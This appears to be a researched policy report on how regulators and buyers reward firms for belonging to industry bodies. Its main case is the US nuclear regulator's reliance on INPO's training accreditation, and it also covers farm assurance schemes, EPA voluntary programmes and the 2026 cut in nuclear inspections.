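# Regulatory deference and procurement preference as rewards for industry-body membership

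## Membership rewards, who gives them and how strong they are

A membership reward is a benefit that a regulator, government or customer gives a firm for belonging to an industry body, signing its code or passing its checks. The benefit may be fewer inspections, an easier way to show that the firm obeys the law, a stronger position in court or a better chance of winning contracts. Regulators have given such rewards for decades in food, finance, pollution control and nuclear power. They are newer in AI. The EU published a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and several American plans would give legal protection to AI firms that pass a private body's checks.

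Firms let a private body monitor them, so the state or the customer has less monitoring to do, and the firms get a reward in return. Whether the public gains depends on how good the private monitoring is and whether the reward is large enough to bring firms in.

### What an industry body does, and why a firm might stay out

An industry body is an organisation that firms in one trade set up and fund to set standards for them, and it may also check whether they comply. The best-known American example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO's directors later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, that within weeks of the accident many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other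 focus on safety. INPO's purpose is to push plants beyond the legal minimum, which the NRC still enforces, towards what INPO calls excellence.

INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Most of the budget comes from dues that rise with the number of sites and reactors a member runs. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, watch the operating crews handle simulated emergencies, score the plant from 1 to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the result. Between visits, staff in Atlanta follow the plant's data for early signs of decline.

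Membership requires more than dues. Utilities lend INPO their own employees for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected them to supply about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. Members must also let outsiders document problems at their plants. These findings affect their insurance premiums, because members of the industry's mutual insurer have told INPO to give it copies of the evaluation reports. To address fears of exposure, INPO bars members from sharing the reports outside their own organisations, and members try to keep them out of lawsuits. Companies designing new reactors also want to protect their intellectual property, as an INPO executive acknowledged to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to them.

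Apart from cost, a self-interested nuclear company has a reason to stay out and let its rivals join. An accident at one plant damages every nuclear company, so each gains when the others are careful, whether or not it pays for the body that makes them careful. The founders of INPO seem to have understood this. An NRC planning paper (1979) recorded that utility chief executives still had to be convinced that INPO was useful, and that participation would probably be a condition of joining a planned mutual insurance scheme. The tie to insurance lasted. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO wrote that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance.

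### Regulators and buyers

Insurers matter in nuclear power, but in most trades the rewards come from regulators or from buyers.

*Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008), a study of voluntary programmes at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), points out that a private scheme may hope for a regulator's goodwill towards its members but, unlike a regulator, cannot relax a rule or cancel an inspection. Regulators usually offer these rewards so that they can concentrate on the firms that need watching, but they must defend them in public. When the EPA proposed wider benefits for members of one programme, environmental groups objected to the reduced oversight, and the agency's own inspector general found that some members performed worse than the average for their sector.

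Buyers can rely on certificates more easily than regulators can. A supermarket that wants safe milk can send auditors to every farm or accept a certificate from someone who has already audited them, and it doesn't have to explain its choice to anyone. It rewards certified suppliers with business. The certificate brings a procurement preference if it improves a supplier's chances of winning a contract, and is a procurement condition if the supplier cannot win without it.

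In British farming, both regulators and buyers reward membership of private "farm assurance" schemes such as Red Tractor, which send auditors to check farms against published standards. Food hygiene inspectors make fewer visits to farms that pass. Buyers also rely on the schemes and sometimes require them. Most major British grocers require an environmental certificate called LEAF Marque, according to *Purpose, scope and value of farm assurance* (2026), a paper from the NFU, the farmers' union, and AHDB, the farm levy board. Some banks offer cheaper or otherwise better terms to farms that hold the certificate.

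### Joining, signing and holding a certificate

The word "member" covers several quite different acts, and using it loosely causes problems. A utility that *joins* INPO pays dues, may have executives on the board, and receives repeated visits from INPO staff.

A firm can also sign a pledge. In 1991 the EPA launched the 33/50 programme, which aimed to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. To take part, a manager wrote a short letter promising to cut any one of the chemicals by any amount, and the agency sent back a certificate of appreciation. Coglianese and Nash report that the EPA never checked whether individual companies kept their promises, and that in up to 40% of cases it could not tell from the letter what reduction the company had promised. Signatories cut the target chemicals by 49% between 1991 and 1994, against 30% for other firms. But firms that were already cutting had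 more reason to sign, and a later analysis that set aside two chemicals due for a treaty ban found no effect in most industries. Signing the EU's AI code is a stronger commitment, because the code is public and the authority that enforces the underlying law watches the signatories.

Finally, a firm can *hold a certificate* from a body it does not belong to. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. An outside auditor checks a factory against the standard, but the factory never joins the organisation that wrote it. Coglianese and Nash still refer to ISO 14001's "members", and Red Tractor calls its farms "members" too, although a farm mainly has to pass an audit.

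A firm that signs has only made a promise. A certificate is better because it is evidence of what an auditor saw on the day of the audit, though that evidence can become outdated. Only joining an industry body commits the firm to a continuing relationship with people who know its trade and will return in two years, and even then the regulator may never see what they find.

### A scale of strength

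When a regulator relies on a private body's finding in place of some or all of its own checking, it practises regulatory deference. The amount varies a great deal. From weakest to strongest, a regulator or legislature can go this far:

1. *The regulator reads the body's findings.* INPO's 2007 report encouraged plants to let the NRC review their INPO evaluations on site. The NRC still did its own inspections.
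2. *The regulator inspects members less.* Under the Food Standards Agency's *Earned Recognition*, British authorities inspect compliant members of approved schemes less often. For dairy hygiene the gap is large: one visit every ten years for assured farms, and one every six months to two years for the rest.
3. *The regulator accepts the body's approval as one means of compliance.* The NRC treats INPO's accreditation of a plant's training programmes this way.
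4. *The law presumes compliance.* If a product meets a European harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EU law calls this a presumption of conformity.
5. *Only members may operate or sell.* An American securities broker-dealer may not begin business until it has joined a self-regulatory organisation, the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission) tells applicants. For most firms that means the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

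The third step, an accepted means of compliance, rests on the regulator's own judgement that a route is good enough, and the regulator can change that judgement. The fourth, a presumption of conformity, is set in legislation and binds the authorities, who must let the product move freely across the EU. Firms don't have to take the favoured route in either case. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page says that manufacturers may choose another technical solution, and *European standards*, from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, adds that they must then prove that the product meets the requirements. The reward is relief from that burden of proof, and it goes to anyone who meets the standard, whether or not they belong to an industry body.

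Regulators often learn less about firms as they defer more to the private body. INPO's member plants could show the NRC their actual evaluations and got little in return. Red Tractor, by contrast, told farmers in *Member Matters* (2022) that it does not share individual assessment results with regulators. It only tells them which farms are assured, and those farms get fewer visits. The public is protected by a separate check, in which enforcement authorities inspect a percentage of scheme members to see whether the scheme's assurances are reliable.

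When membership matters most to a firm, the state tends to step back in, because the more a private body's decision can harm a firm, the harder it seems to be to leave that decision without public review. The evidence here is a single case, brought by the broker Alpine against FINRA. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, explains that expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry. Under FINRA's fast-track procedure, expulsion took effect at once, and the SEC's review could come weeks or months later, when the firm was already out of business. A federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine that way, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge. Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* explains that FINRA therefore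 keeps its structure but must allow SEC review before an expulsion order takes effect.

### When joining pays

Political scientists treat bodies and schemes of this sort as clubs. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, argue that a firm decides whether to join by comparing the benefits and costs it perceives, and that those perceptions depend on the economic and policy setting. For rewards from regulators and buyers, the comparison fits on one line. A firm joins if

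(O − M) + V > F

where O is the cost of satisfying the regulator from outside, M is the same cost for a member, V is the value of the contracts that membership wins, and F is the cost of membership itself, including dues, staff time and whatever the firm loses by exposing its faults. The difference O − M is the regulator's reward, V is the buyers' reward, and O on its own is the price of the outside option, meaning what a firm must do if it does not join.

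If, using invented numbers in millions of dollars a year, O = 12, M = 5, V = 4 and F = 10, the left side is (12 − 5) + 4 = 11. This is more than 10, so the firm joins.

Suppose the regulator loosens regulation for everyone, so that members' costs fall from 5 to 3 and outsiders' costs fall from 12 to 6. The membership scheme hasn't changed, but the left side is now (6 − 3) + 4 = 7, and the firm leaves. To keep it, buyers would have to offer more than 7 in contracts, or the body would have to cut the cost of membership below 7, perhaps by asking less of its members. A general loosening of regulation can therefore weaken a private safety body or leave it without members, even if nobody intends that.

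The EPA's experience suggests that real firms make roughly this calculation. Its Performance Track programme, launched in 2000, gave member facilities a low priority for routine inspections and relief from some reporting and permit rules. The agency valued the regulatory relief at about $1,350 a year per facility. To join, a facility needed an independently assessed environmental management system, a clean compliance record and a 29-page application, and it then had to send the EPA an 11-page report every year. After nearly eight years the programme had a little over 500 members, about a tenth of the number of American facilities with ISO 14001 certificates. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to politics. An agency that offers a bigger reward attracts critics, who force it to demand more of entrants, so F rises along with O − M.

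Rewards can also work without being written into any rules. The EPA said that joining the 33/50 programme would not affect enforcement, but Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators scrutinised participating firms less, and that firms joined because they expected this.

The formula leaves out what a body does for its members directly. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million. If INPO's advice prevents one such shutdown every few years, a utility might keep paying its dues without any reward from the NRC. One can subtract these savings from F, but a company that has never run a reactor has no experience from which to estimate them.

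### Four questions for every case

The cases differ too much in law and in trade for a single verdict, but the same four questions apply to each.

Who gives the reward? A regulator, a legislature and a customer have different things to offer and different reasons to stop offering them.

What earns it? The answer may be joining, signing or passing a check, and official descriptions often blur them.

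The strength of a membership reward depends on what happens to firms that stay out. If they face hardly any extra work, the reward is weak. If they would have to close, as American brokers would, membership is effectively compulsory.

An official can take the reward away from one firm, as when a British enforcement authority withdraws a farm's reduced inspections. A firm can also lose the reward by leaving the industry body. The power company NextEra quit the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, in January 2018, and within weeks it was suing over access to a database that plants use to screen workers, as Williams (2018) reported in *Nuclear Energy Institute sued by former member*. The reward can also shrink because the regulator eases off on everyone, as in the invented example, even though every member has kept its side of the bargain.

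## How the US nuclear regulator accepts the industry's accreditation of training

A nuclear plant can satisfy the NRC's training rules by having INPO accredit its training programmes, and the NRC then does not routinely inspect that training. American hospitals qualify for Medicare through private accreditors in much the same way. The NRC and the nuclear industry took ten years to settle the terms, and the NRC issued a binding rule only after losing in court.

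### A rule the industry did not want

In 1979 a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that poor training added significantly to the risks of nuclear plants. Congress responded with section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983. The section gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" setting instructional requirements for plant staff. Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut wrote it, and the bill's managers added it on the last day of the session, too late for any committee to review it. No earlier federal statute seems to have used the phrase "regulatory guidance".

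The NRC's staff had a rule ready in February 1984. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a staff history of the episode, the rule would have required each utility to determine what every job at its plant demanded and train people accordingly, using a method borrowed from the Department of Defense. The NRC would have judged whether the training was suitable and effective.

INPO had already begun judging training programmes itself. Its accrediting board first met in August 1983 and approved five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, asked the commissioners to hold off on a rule, saying it would "end the march to excellence". An official of NUMARC, a new industry committee, feared that it would "destroy industry initiative". On this view, utilities would do no more than the NRC required. But in a related dispute over how much experience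 a shift crew needs, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

In March 1985 the commissioners adopted most of the industry's position in a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation programme, listed five elements of an acceptable training programme and put off any rule for two years. NUMARC had promised that every plant fuelled before 1985 would get ten key training programmes ready for accreditation. The industry also faced pressure from Congress, where Senator Patrick Moynihan had just introduced a bill to set up a National Academy for Nuclear Safety that would train plant staff. By September INPO had its own National Academy for Nuclear Training in Atlanta.

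INPO moved quickly during the trial and had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites within five months of opening the academy. Its president, Zack Pate, told the NRC that INPO would publicly identify utilities that missed their deadlines. NRC staff accompanied INPO's visiting teams, watched the accrediting board at work and audited programmes at eight utilities. In November 1988 the NRC declared the programme effective and reissued its policy statement with small changes. One change ended the discretion NRC staff had exercised in inspection and enforcement while the industry set up its programmes.

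### Public Citizen v. NRC

The advocacy group Public Citizen thought Congress had asked for rules, and petitioned the NRC for them in 1986. It also sued and lost, because the court found the suit too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal of the petition. The NRC reconsidered the question in 1988 and reissued its statement, which gave Public Citizen a second chance to sue.

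Wald (1990), chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote the court's opinion in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. She accepted that "regulatory guidance" could mean mere advice, but noted that Congress had also told the NRC to establish "requirements", a word it normally uses when it means to bind people. Congress had used the same word in laws on firefighting equipment in coal mines and the language skills of diplomats, where it was clearly binding. Wald held that a court must read a vague term in the light of a clear one, and that the NRC had done the reverse.

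As a fallback, the NRC argued that its policy statement worked as a requirement in practice, because a utility that ignored it would have to justify itself or face enforcement. But the agency's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the NRC could not act against a plant merely for departing from the statement. It would have to show that the plant was unsafe under the law and its other rules, as if the statement did not exist. Wald wrote that most or even all utilities might be following the statement voluntarily, but that to call this a requirement was "to mock the word".

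The NRC and the industry also repeated the 1984 warning that a legal minimum would make plants less safe because utilities would do no more than it required. Wald did not rule on whether this was true. She reasoned that Congress had chosen its means, and that anyone who disagreed with the choice should take the argument to Congress.

Wald noted that an agency is normally free to rely on encouragement if it thinks that will work. The NRC lost because one statute removed that freedom, so the ruling doesn't stop regulators in other fields from backing a private body's checks with only a policy statement.

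The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in June 1990, and in November the Supreme Court turned down an industry petition. Four appeals judges thought Wald's panel had in effect deleted the words about guidance from the statute. They still voted against a rehearing, partly because they expected the NRC could write "regulations" that kept most of the flexibility it wanted.

### The rule of 1993

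In 1991 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unanimously rejected their staff's first draft of a training rule, saying it was "highly prescriptive" and might disrupt programmes that already worked. They asked instead for a rule that required the industry's existing training method and covered only the jobs covered by accreditation from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.120, was published in April 1993 and requires every nuclear power plant to maintain a training programme derived from a "systems approach to training". It covers nine kinds of staff, including electricians, mechanics, chemistry technicians and shift supervisors. Control-room operators, who need a personal licence from the NRC, come under a separate rule, 10 CFR Part 55.

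The reward for accreditation is in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule. In the preamble to *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993), the NRC accepts continued accreditation, together with effective implementation of the accredited programme, as a means of demonstrating compliance. The text of the rule does not mention INPO. A plant could also comply without accreditation, but the NRC would then inspect its programme.

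Several commenters asked the NRC to declare that accreditation amounted to complete compliance. The NRC did not go that far. It insisted on effective implementation, so a plant can hold a valid accreditation and still break the rule if it trains its people badly. Commenters also wanted the agency to endorse another private scheme, which certified radiation protection technicians. The NRC replied that a plant could use outside training of this kind but would have to check for itself that the training was good enough, whereas INPO's accreditation came with the regulator's assurance.

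Accredited plants had almost nothing to change, and all existing plants were accredited. The NRC expected no additional cost for them. Nearly all the comments came from people directly involved in the industry, and the only change the NRC made in response was to rename one job category to match INPO's name for it.

The staff's 1984 proposal and the 1993 rule used the same training method, and both let each utility decide what its jobs demanded. In 1984 the NRC's staff meant to evaluate every plant's training themselves, but in 1993 the agency accepted the accrediting board's evaluation and promised its own inspections only where there was none. The industry therefore failed to prevent a rule but kept what it cared about most, evaluation by the accrediting board. Wilkinson's prediction that a rule would halt accreditation did not come true, but this is weak evidence against him because the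 commissioners designed the 1993 rule to leave accreditation alone.

### The five elements

Under the systems approach, a plant must follow a set process to develop its training, but it chooses the content. Suppose a plant replaces a pump with a new model that operators must start differently. The five elements would then apply as follows.

1. *Analysis of the job.* Trainers compare the change with the list of tasks that operators must be able to do, and work out what new knowledge or skill it demands.
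2. *Learning objectives.* They write down what an operator must be able to do with the new pump, in what conditions and to what standard.
3. *Design and implementation.* They prepare a lesson or a simulator session and teach it.
4. *Evaluation of the trainees.* They test each operator against the objectives.
5. *Evaluation and revision of the programme.* Managers watch how operators handle the pump on the job, and the trainers change the course if mistakes continue.

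The NRC chose this approach partly because outsiders can audit it, since each step produces documents and depends on the step before. The NRC's draft guidance for its own reviewers, *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* (published in July 2026 as a revision of NUREG-1220), describes a check called a vertical slice. An inspector picks one task and follows it through every step, from the job analysis to the plant's own evaluation of the training.

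The guidance also warns reviewers against checking only that documents exist. In one example, a plant scores 1 on the checklist because it has carried out its job analysis and filed the results. But it scores 0 for quality because someone has recorded a task as needing no training when the analysis shows that it does, so trainees will never learn it.

### The team and the Board

A plant has 12 accredited programmes, six for operators and six for maintenance and technical staff, according to the plant operator Entergy in *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*. For most of the scheme's history, INPO has sent a team to the site to examine them. The team then reports to the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, and the plant's representatives appear before the Board to answer questions. The NRC nominates some of the Board's members, who have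 full votes but cannot be NRC employees.

NRC observers have generally thought that the Board does its job well. In 2003 they watched 21 sessions covering 20 sites. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) records that members came well prepared and were sceptical of glowing reports from INPO's teams. However, one observer noticed that just before a plant's representatives came in, Board members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do. The NRC raised this with INPO, because such worries shouldn't influence the decision.

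In 2016 INPO told the NRC that plants would have to renew their accreditation every six years instead of every four, and that it had cut the number of accreditation objectives from six to three. According to the NRC's summary of that year's training meeting with INPO (Scheetz, 2016), a member of a reactor operators' society asked whether six years was too long. INPO answered that it staggers operator and technical programmes, so that each plant comes up for renewal every three years, and that it had added a training specialist to its regular plant evaluations.

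INPO then planned a larger change for July 2023, replacing the team visit with continuous monitoring and many smaller site visits. USA, an alliance of nuclear utilities, told its members beforehand that INPO was also trying to eliminate "low-value aspects of accreditation". INPO may learn more about a plant this way than from a single team visit, but an NRC observer who attends one of the smaller visits probably sees less of the evidence.

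### Probation and withdrawal

The Board can grant or renew accreditation, put a programme on probation for a fixed period, or withdraw accreditation altogether.

A plant on probation may still be obeying the law, because INPO accredits programmes to its standard of excellence, which is above the legal minimum. When the Board puts a plant on probation, NRC staff read INPO's report, discuss it with the plant and decide whether the problems affect safety. If they don't, the NRC need do nothing more. The NRC inspector's public report records that someone reviewed the accreditation report but, under the practice described in the NRC's history, omits the accreditation status. A resident near the plant would not learn from it that the Board had acted, so it does little to cause the public embarrassment that Pate once promised slow utilities.

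Withdrawal of accreditation is more serious. According to *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), the NRC inspection procedure in force since January 2026, the NRC would no longer be assured that the plant complied with the rules, and the plant would have to justify its training. The NRC would draw up an inspection plan for the plant's problems, review it at least once a year, and inspect at suitable intervals until the Board restored accreditation. Previously, the NRC would have inspected at once if the training process had broken down. It now expects to inspect in most cases, but allows that the problems could be too minor for further action.

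According to the procedure, the Board has not yet withdrawn accreditation from any programme. Plants may have fixed their faults during probation, as intended. Or the Board may be reluctant to withdraw accreditation because the consequences are so large, as the 2003 question about harm to a plant would suggest. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the NRC should be careful about treating continued accreditation as a reliable indicator of good training, as it has repeatedly done, because every plant has so far kept its accreditation.

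### What the NRC still does itself

INPO and the NRC set out their division of labour in a memorandum of agreement, most recently in December 2022, which isn't legally enforceable. The NRC recognises accreditation as one way to meet the training rules, but doesn't require it, and explains that this recognition encourages industry initiative and "reduces evaluation and inspection activities". The NRC also agrees not to reproduce INPO's training documents in its own, or to cite them as a way of meeting its requirements, to avoid appearing to turn them into regulations. INPO can therefore revise its standards without a federal rulemaking, though the NRC reviews the changes and can reconsider its endorsement if it objects to them.

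The two organisations meet once a year to discuss training, and the NRC announced the 2026 meeting, on 26 August, under the same agreement. Miller (2023), the NRC's summary of the 2023 meeting, lists four ways the NRC judges the results of training under the agreement. The NRC examines new operators before licensing them, audits or monitors the examinations that licensed operators must keep passing, follows trends in events that involve human error, and inspects training when there is a reason to.

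The examinations are the strongest of these checks, because an operator must pass them regardless of what INPO thinks of the plant's courses, but they cover only licensed staff. The agreement provides no equivalent for mechanics, electricians and chemistry technicians, so the NRC relies on accreditation and on signs that something has gone wrong. Inspections "for cause" are rare, and there were none in 2003.

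NRC inspectors have found faults in accredited training. In 2003 a marking error at one plant allowed operators who had failed a written examination to return to shift and handle the reactor controls. At another plant, inspectors reviewing how it dealt with problems in general found that the lesson plans for some systems were technically wrong and that instructors didn't know the plant well enough. That plant suspended its courses for new operators while its staff corrected the material.

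The NRC's overall figures are more comforting, but they depend on how inspectors classify what they find. According to the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023), inspectors attributed only 6 of their 425 findings in 2022 to training, and all 6 were of very low safety significance. In its report for 2003, the NRC traced 166 of 4,378 human performance problems to training. It attributed almost 40% of a separate group of 1,416 to poor work practices or weak "skill of the craft", but acknowledged that it could not tell how many of those also came from training.

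NRC staff also observe INPO directly, attending one accreditation visit and some Board meetings each year. At the 2016 meeting the NRC warned that its budget "may restrict NRC monitoring of INPO activities" and said it was reconsidering how much oversight it needed. The worry seems to have passed for Board meetings, since NRC staff attended 19 of 20 in the year to May 2023. Most were held online, which must have made attendance cheaper. But INPO made 22 accreditation visits between May 2021 and May 2022, so by observing one a year the NRC sees about one in twenty. These arrangements predate the inspection cuts of 2026.

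### Reactors that INPO does not yet accredit

Under the July 2026 draft of NUREG-1220, accreditation remains an acceptable way to meet the training rules for the large light-water reactors that American utilities now run. The NRC says it does not intend the new guidance to add requirements for accredited programmes. The draft is open for comment and, as guidance, is not binding.

Companies planning advanced reactors cannot yet get this reward. As of 2026, INPO had not developed an accreditation programme for those reactors, so NRC staff would have to review and approve the companies' training. INPO told the NRC in 2023 that it had begun talking to some suppliers of small reactors. NRC staff, who were drafting guidance for unaccredited programmes, wanted to be more closely involved than usual.

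The NRC is adapting its own review in the meantime. In *Informing NUREG-1220 for Advanced and Microreactors*, Correll and Fanella (2025) asked companies and the public to discuss training guidance that would work for any reactor technology. Under the 2026 draft, a microreactor company without the separate departments and job titles of a large plant must explain who will perform each function that the rules assign, and may ask for an exemption where it cannot comply. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, is also writing a template plan for training operators of advanced reactors before they are first licensed. In June 2026 the NRC scheduled a meeting to discuss its comments on the plan. If the NRC accepts it, companies could adopt it instead of writing their own, but no private body would yet be checking whether they followed it.

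### Going without accreditation

A plant without accreditation must meet the same rule and show the NRC directly that it does. It builds a training programme on the five elements and keeps the records. NRC staff would normally review every element of a new programme, with interviews and class observations where needed. Later the NRC may inspect the training periodically even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas it inspects an accredited plant's training mainly when performance is poor.

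The one attraction of forgoing accreditation is that a plant then needs to meet only the legal minimum, whereas an accredited plant has to satisfy a Board that asks for excellence. A company could in principle choose the lower standard and accept closer attention from the government.

No operating plant appears to have chosen to go without accreditation. Every existing plant had accredited programmes when the NRC issued its rule in 1993, every operating plant had them in May 2023, and the Board had not withdrawn any accreditation by January 2026. Utilities that belong to INPO for its insurance links and advice already pay much of what accreditation costs, so they would probably save little by giving it up.

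New plants do use the alternative to accreditation for a while, as a stage on the way to becoming accredited. Under the NRC's current rule, the holder of a combined licence to build and run a plant must have its training programme in place 18 months before it is due to load fuel. The NRC recognised in 1993 that no plant would have accreditation that early and did not require it.

The Palisades plant in Michigan shows how strong the incentive to seek accreditation is. It shut down in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, later decided to restart it. Holtec could have asked the NRC to review its training directly. Instead, its contractors spent about 18 months building a programme for INPO, with more than 50 senior trainers and 178,000 hours of instruction, and the plant regained full accreditation in 2025. Even World Nuclear News, a specialist news service, treated accreditation as a legal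 requirement. *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* called it a prerequisite for the restart and said that operators must train at an accredited institution before a plant can receive fuel, which the NRC's rules don't require.

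## Inspection cuts, new reactor companies and the limits of nuclear deference

The NRC relies on INPO more for training than for anything else. In 1990 the industry asked the agency to accept an INPO standard for maintenance too, but the agency wrote its own rule. It also kept its own inspections of engineering, security and emergency planning at every plant. In March 2026 it cut those inspections by 38%, and critics say this hands safety back to the industry. The cut applies only to the large reactors now running. Most of the start-ups testing new designs have not joined INPO so far, and they have little to gain from the NRC by joining.

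### The maintenance standard the NRC turned down

The NRC proposed a maintenance rule in November 1988. In June 1989 the commissioners agreed to hold it back for a trial period, which ran until mid-1991, while the industry tried to improve on its own. They later approved four tests that the industry had to pass to avoid a rule. Two of these were whether utilities had committed to a maintenance standard that the NRC found acceptable, and whether they had a way of evaluating maintenance that would keep performance up.

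In March 1990, INPO compiled a candidate standard, INPO 90-008, from the maintenance passages in the criteria its teams already used to evaluate plants and utilities. NUMARC, the industry committee that had fought the training rule, sent it to the NRC in April and asked the agency to recognise it as the industry's standard.

NRC staff compared INPO 90-008 with their own inspection guidance and reported in January 1991 that it omitted or poorly covered 12 items. INPO was already planning to add some of them, such as long-range maintenance plans and precautions against electric shock. The most difficult gap was that the document did not properly explain how a plant should schedule repairs according to what would happen if the equipment failed. Even so, the staff wrote that they could accept the document once INPO had dealt with their main concerns.

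The commissioners issued a rule anyway, in July 1991, and explained why in a press release, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Requires Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plant Maintenance Programs* (1991). NRC inspectors had found that maintenance programmes were adequate and improving, but plants too often failed to find the root cause of a breakdown, so the same equipment broke down again. NUMARC had made a general commitment to improve, but no individual utility had made one in writing. NUMARC also said every utility would assess its maintenance once over the next four years, and INPO would continue its regular evaluations. The NRC replied that these were mostly reviews of how plants organised their maintenance and "will not alone suffice". It wanted continuing evidence that important equipment worked.

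The missing written commitments show a limit on what an industry body can offer a regulator. NUMARC could speak for the utilities, but the NRC could not hold any one of them to a promise that only NUMARC had made. NUMARC's promise had been enough to delay the training rule in 1985, but there the NRC could see which utilities were keeping up by checking whether each training programme at each plant was accredited. The industry offered no comparable check on maintenance.

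The rule, 10 CFR 50.65, took effect in 1996. It requires each utility to set goals for its important equipment, monitor performance against them and take corrective action when the equipment falls short. For example, if a plant sets a goal that an emergency pump should start on at least 98 of every 100 attempts, and it starts on only 95, the plant must act to correct the problem. A utility can skip this monitoring where it can show that preventive maintenance already keeps the equipment reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* explains that the rule required utilities to find out whether their existing maintenance methods were effective, but did not require new methods or more frequent work.

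Byron Lee of NUMARC wrote to the NRC's chairman in August 1991 that the industry was "surprised" and thought the existing regulations were adequate. He complained that the industry had no chance to comment on a completely new kind of rule, but he promised that NUMARC would write guidance on how to comply. The NRC endorsed that guidance, with some exceptions, as one acceptable way to implement the rule.

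The industry therefore gained an accepted means of compliance for maintenance, as it later did for training, but with less deference from the NRC. The NRC accepts a private board's judgement of a particular plant's training, whereas for maintenance it accepts a method that the industry wrote and has its own inspectors judge whether each plant's maintenance is effective. This acceptance isn't a reward for membership, because a utility could follow the method without belonging to INPO.

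### The inspection cut of 2026

The NRC gives every operating plant the same basic set of inspections, called the baseline, and adds more at plants that perform badly. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to look for improvements in this system, and President Trump's May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". In February 2026 the agency's senior staff official proposed the largest change to the system since it began in 2000. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) puts the existing baseline at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. The proposal, with matching changes to security inspections, would cut this by 38%, to 1,245 hours.

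The reduction is uneven. Emergency preparedness inspections fall by 56% and security inspections by almost half, while reactor safety inspections, which take up most of the inspection time, fall by 30%. The NRC will still station at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Part of the reduction began in July 2025, when inspectors started doing the minimum number of checks their procedures allow instead of an average number.

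The staff's main argument was that plants had become safer while inspection had hardly changed. They relied on these trends:

- Precursor events, meaning faults and upsets that could develop into a serious accident, had fallen by about 60% since 2000.
- Plants had made about half as many emergency shutdowns a year since 2020 as in 2000 to 2004.
- Inspectors had made about 70% fewer serious findings a year since 2015 than in 2000 to 2014. A serious finding here is one that the NRC rates above its lowest grade, "very low safety significance".

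Inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000, so the staff concluded that performance had improved faster than the NRC had reduced its inspections.

The staff acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Emergency shutdowns had risen slightly towards the end of the period, and some of the fall in serious findings came from a change in how the NRC grades security problems. The staff also could not calculate how many inspection hours a plant of a given quality needs. They listed drawbacks of the cut, including that inspectors might miss hidden faults or notice early signs of decline later.

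The comparison with 2000 also leaves out the rise in baseline inspection to nearly 2,400 hours a year in 2007 to 2012, before it fell again. Crowell calls the comparison somewhat misleading for this reason in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. Because the NRC was inspecting plants more than in 2000 for some of the years in which they improved, the trends can't show that plants would have improved as much with less inspection, or that they will stay as good with much less.

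### Whether the cut is a membership reward

The staff attributed the improvement to modifications that made plants less vulnerable, better maintenance programmes and extra safety equipment. They did not cite INPO as a reason, and King's main paper does not mention it. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver credited equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and programmes that direct effort to the greatest risks. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency's public explanation, does not mention INPO either.

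INPO may still have contributed to the results, since improving maintenance is part of its work. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Morgan Lewis, names INPO among the contributors to the fleet's safety. But every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

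The cut applies to all the large reactors now running, whether or not their operators belong to INPO, so it is not a membership reward. A utility that left INPO might lose its training accreditation and its insurance, but nothing in the decision would restore its old inspection hours. Because the cut lowers the cost of satisfying the regulator equally for members and outsiders, it gives no utility a new reason to join.

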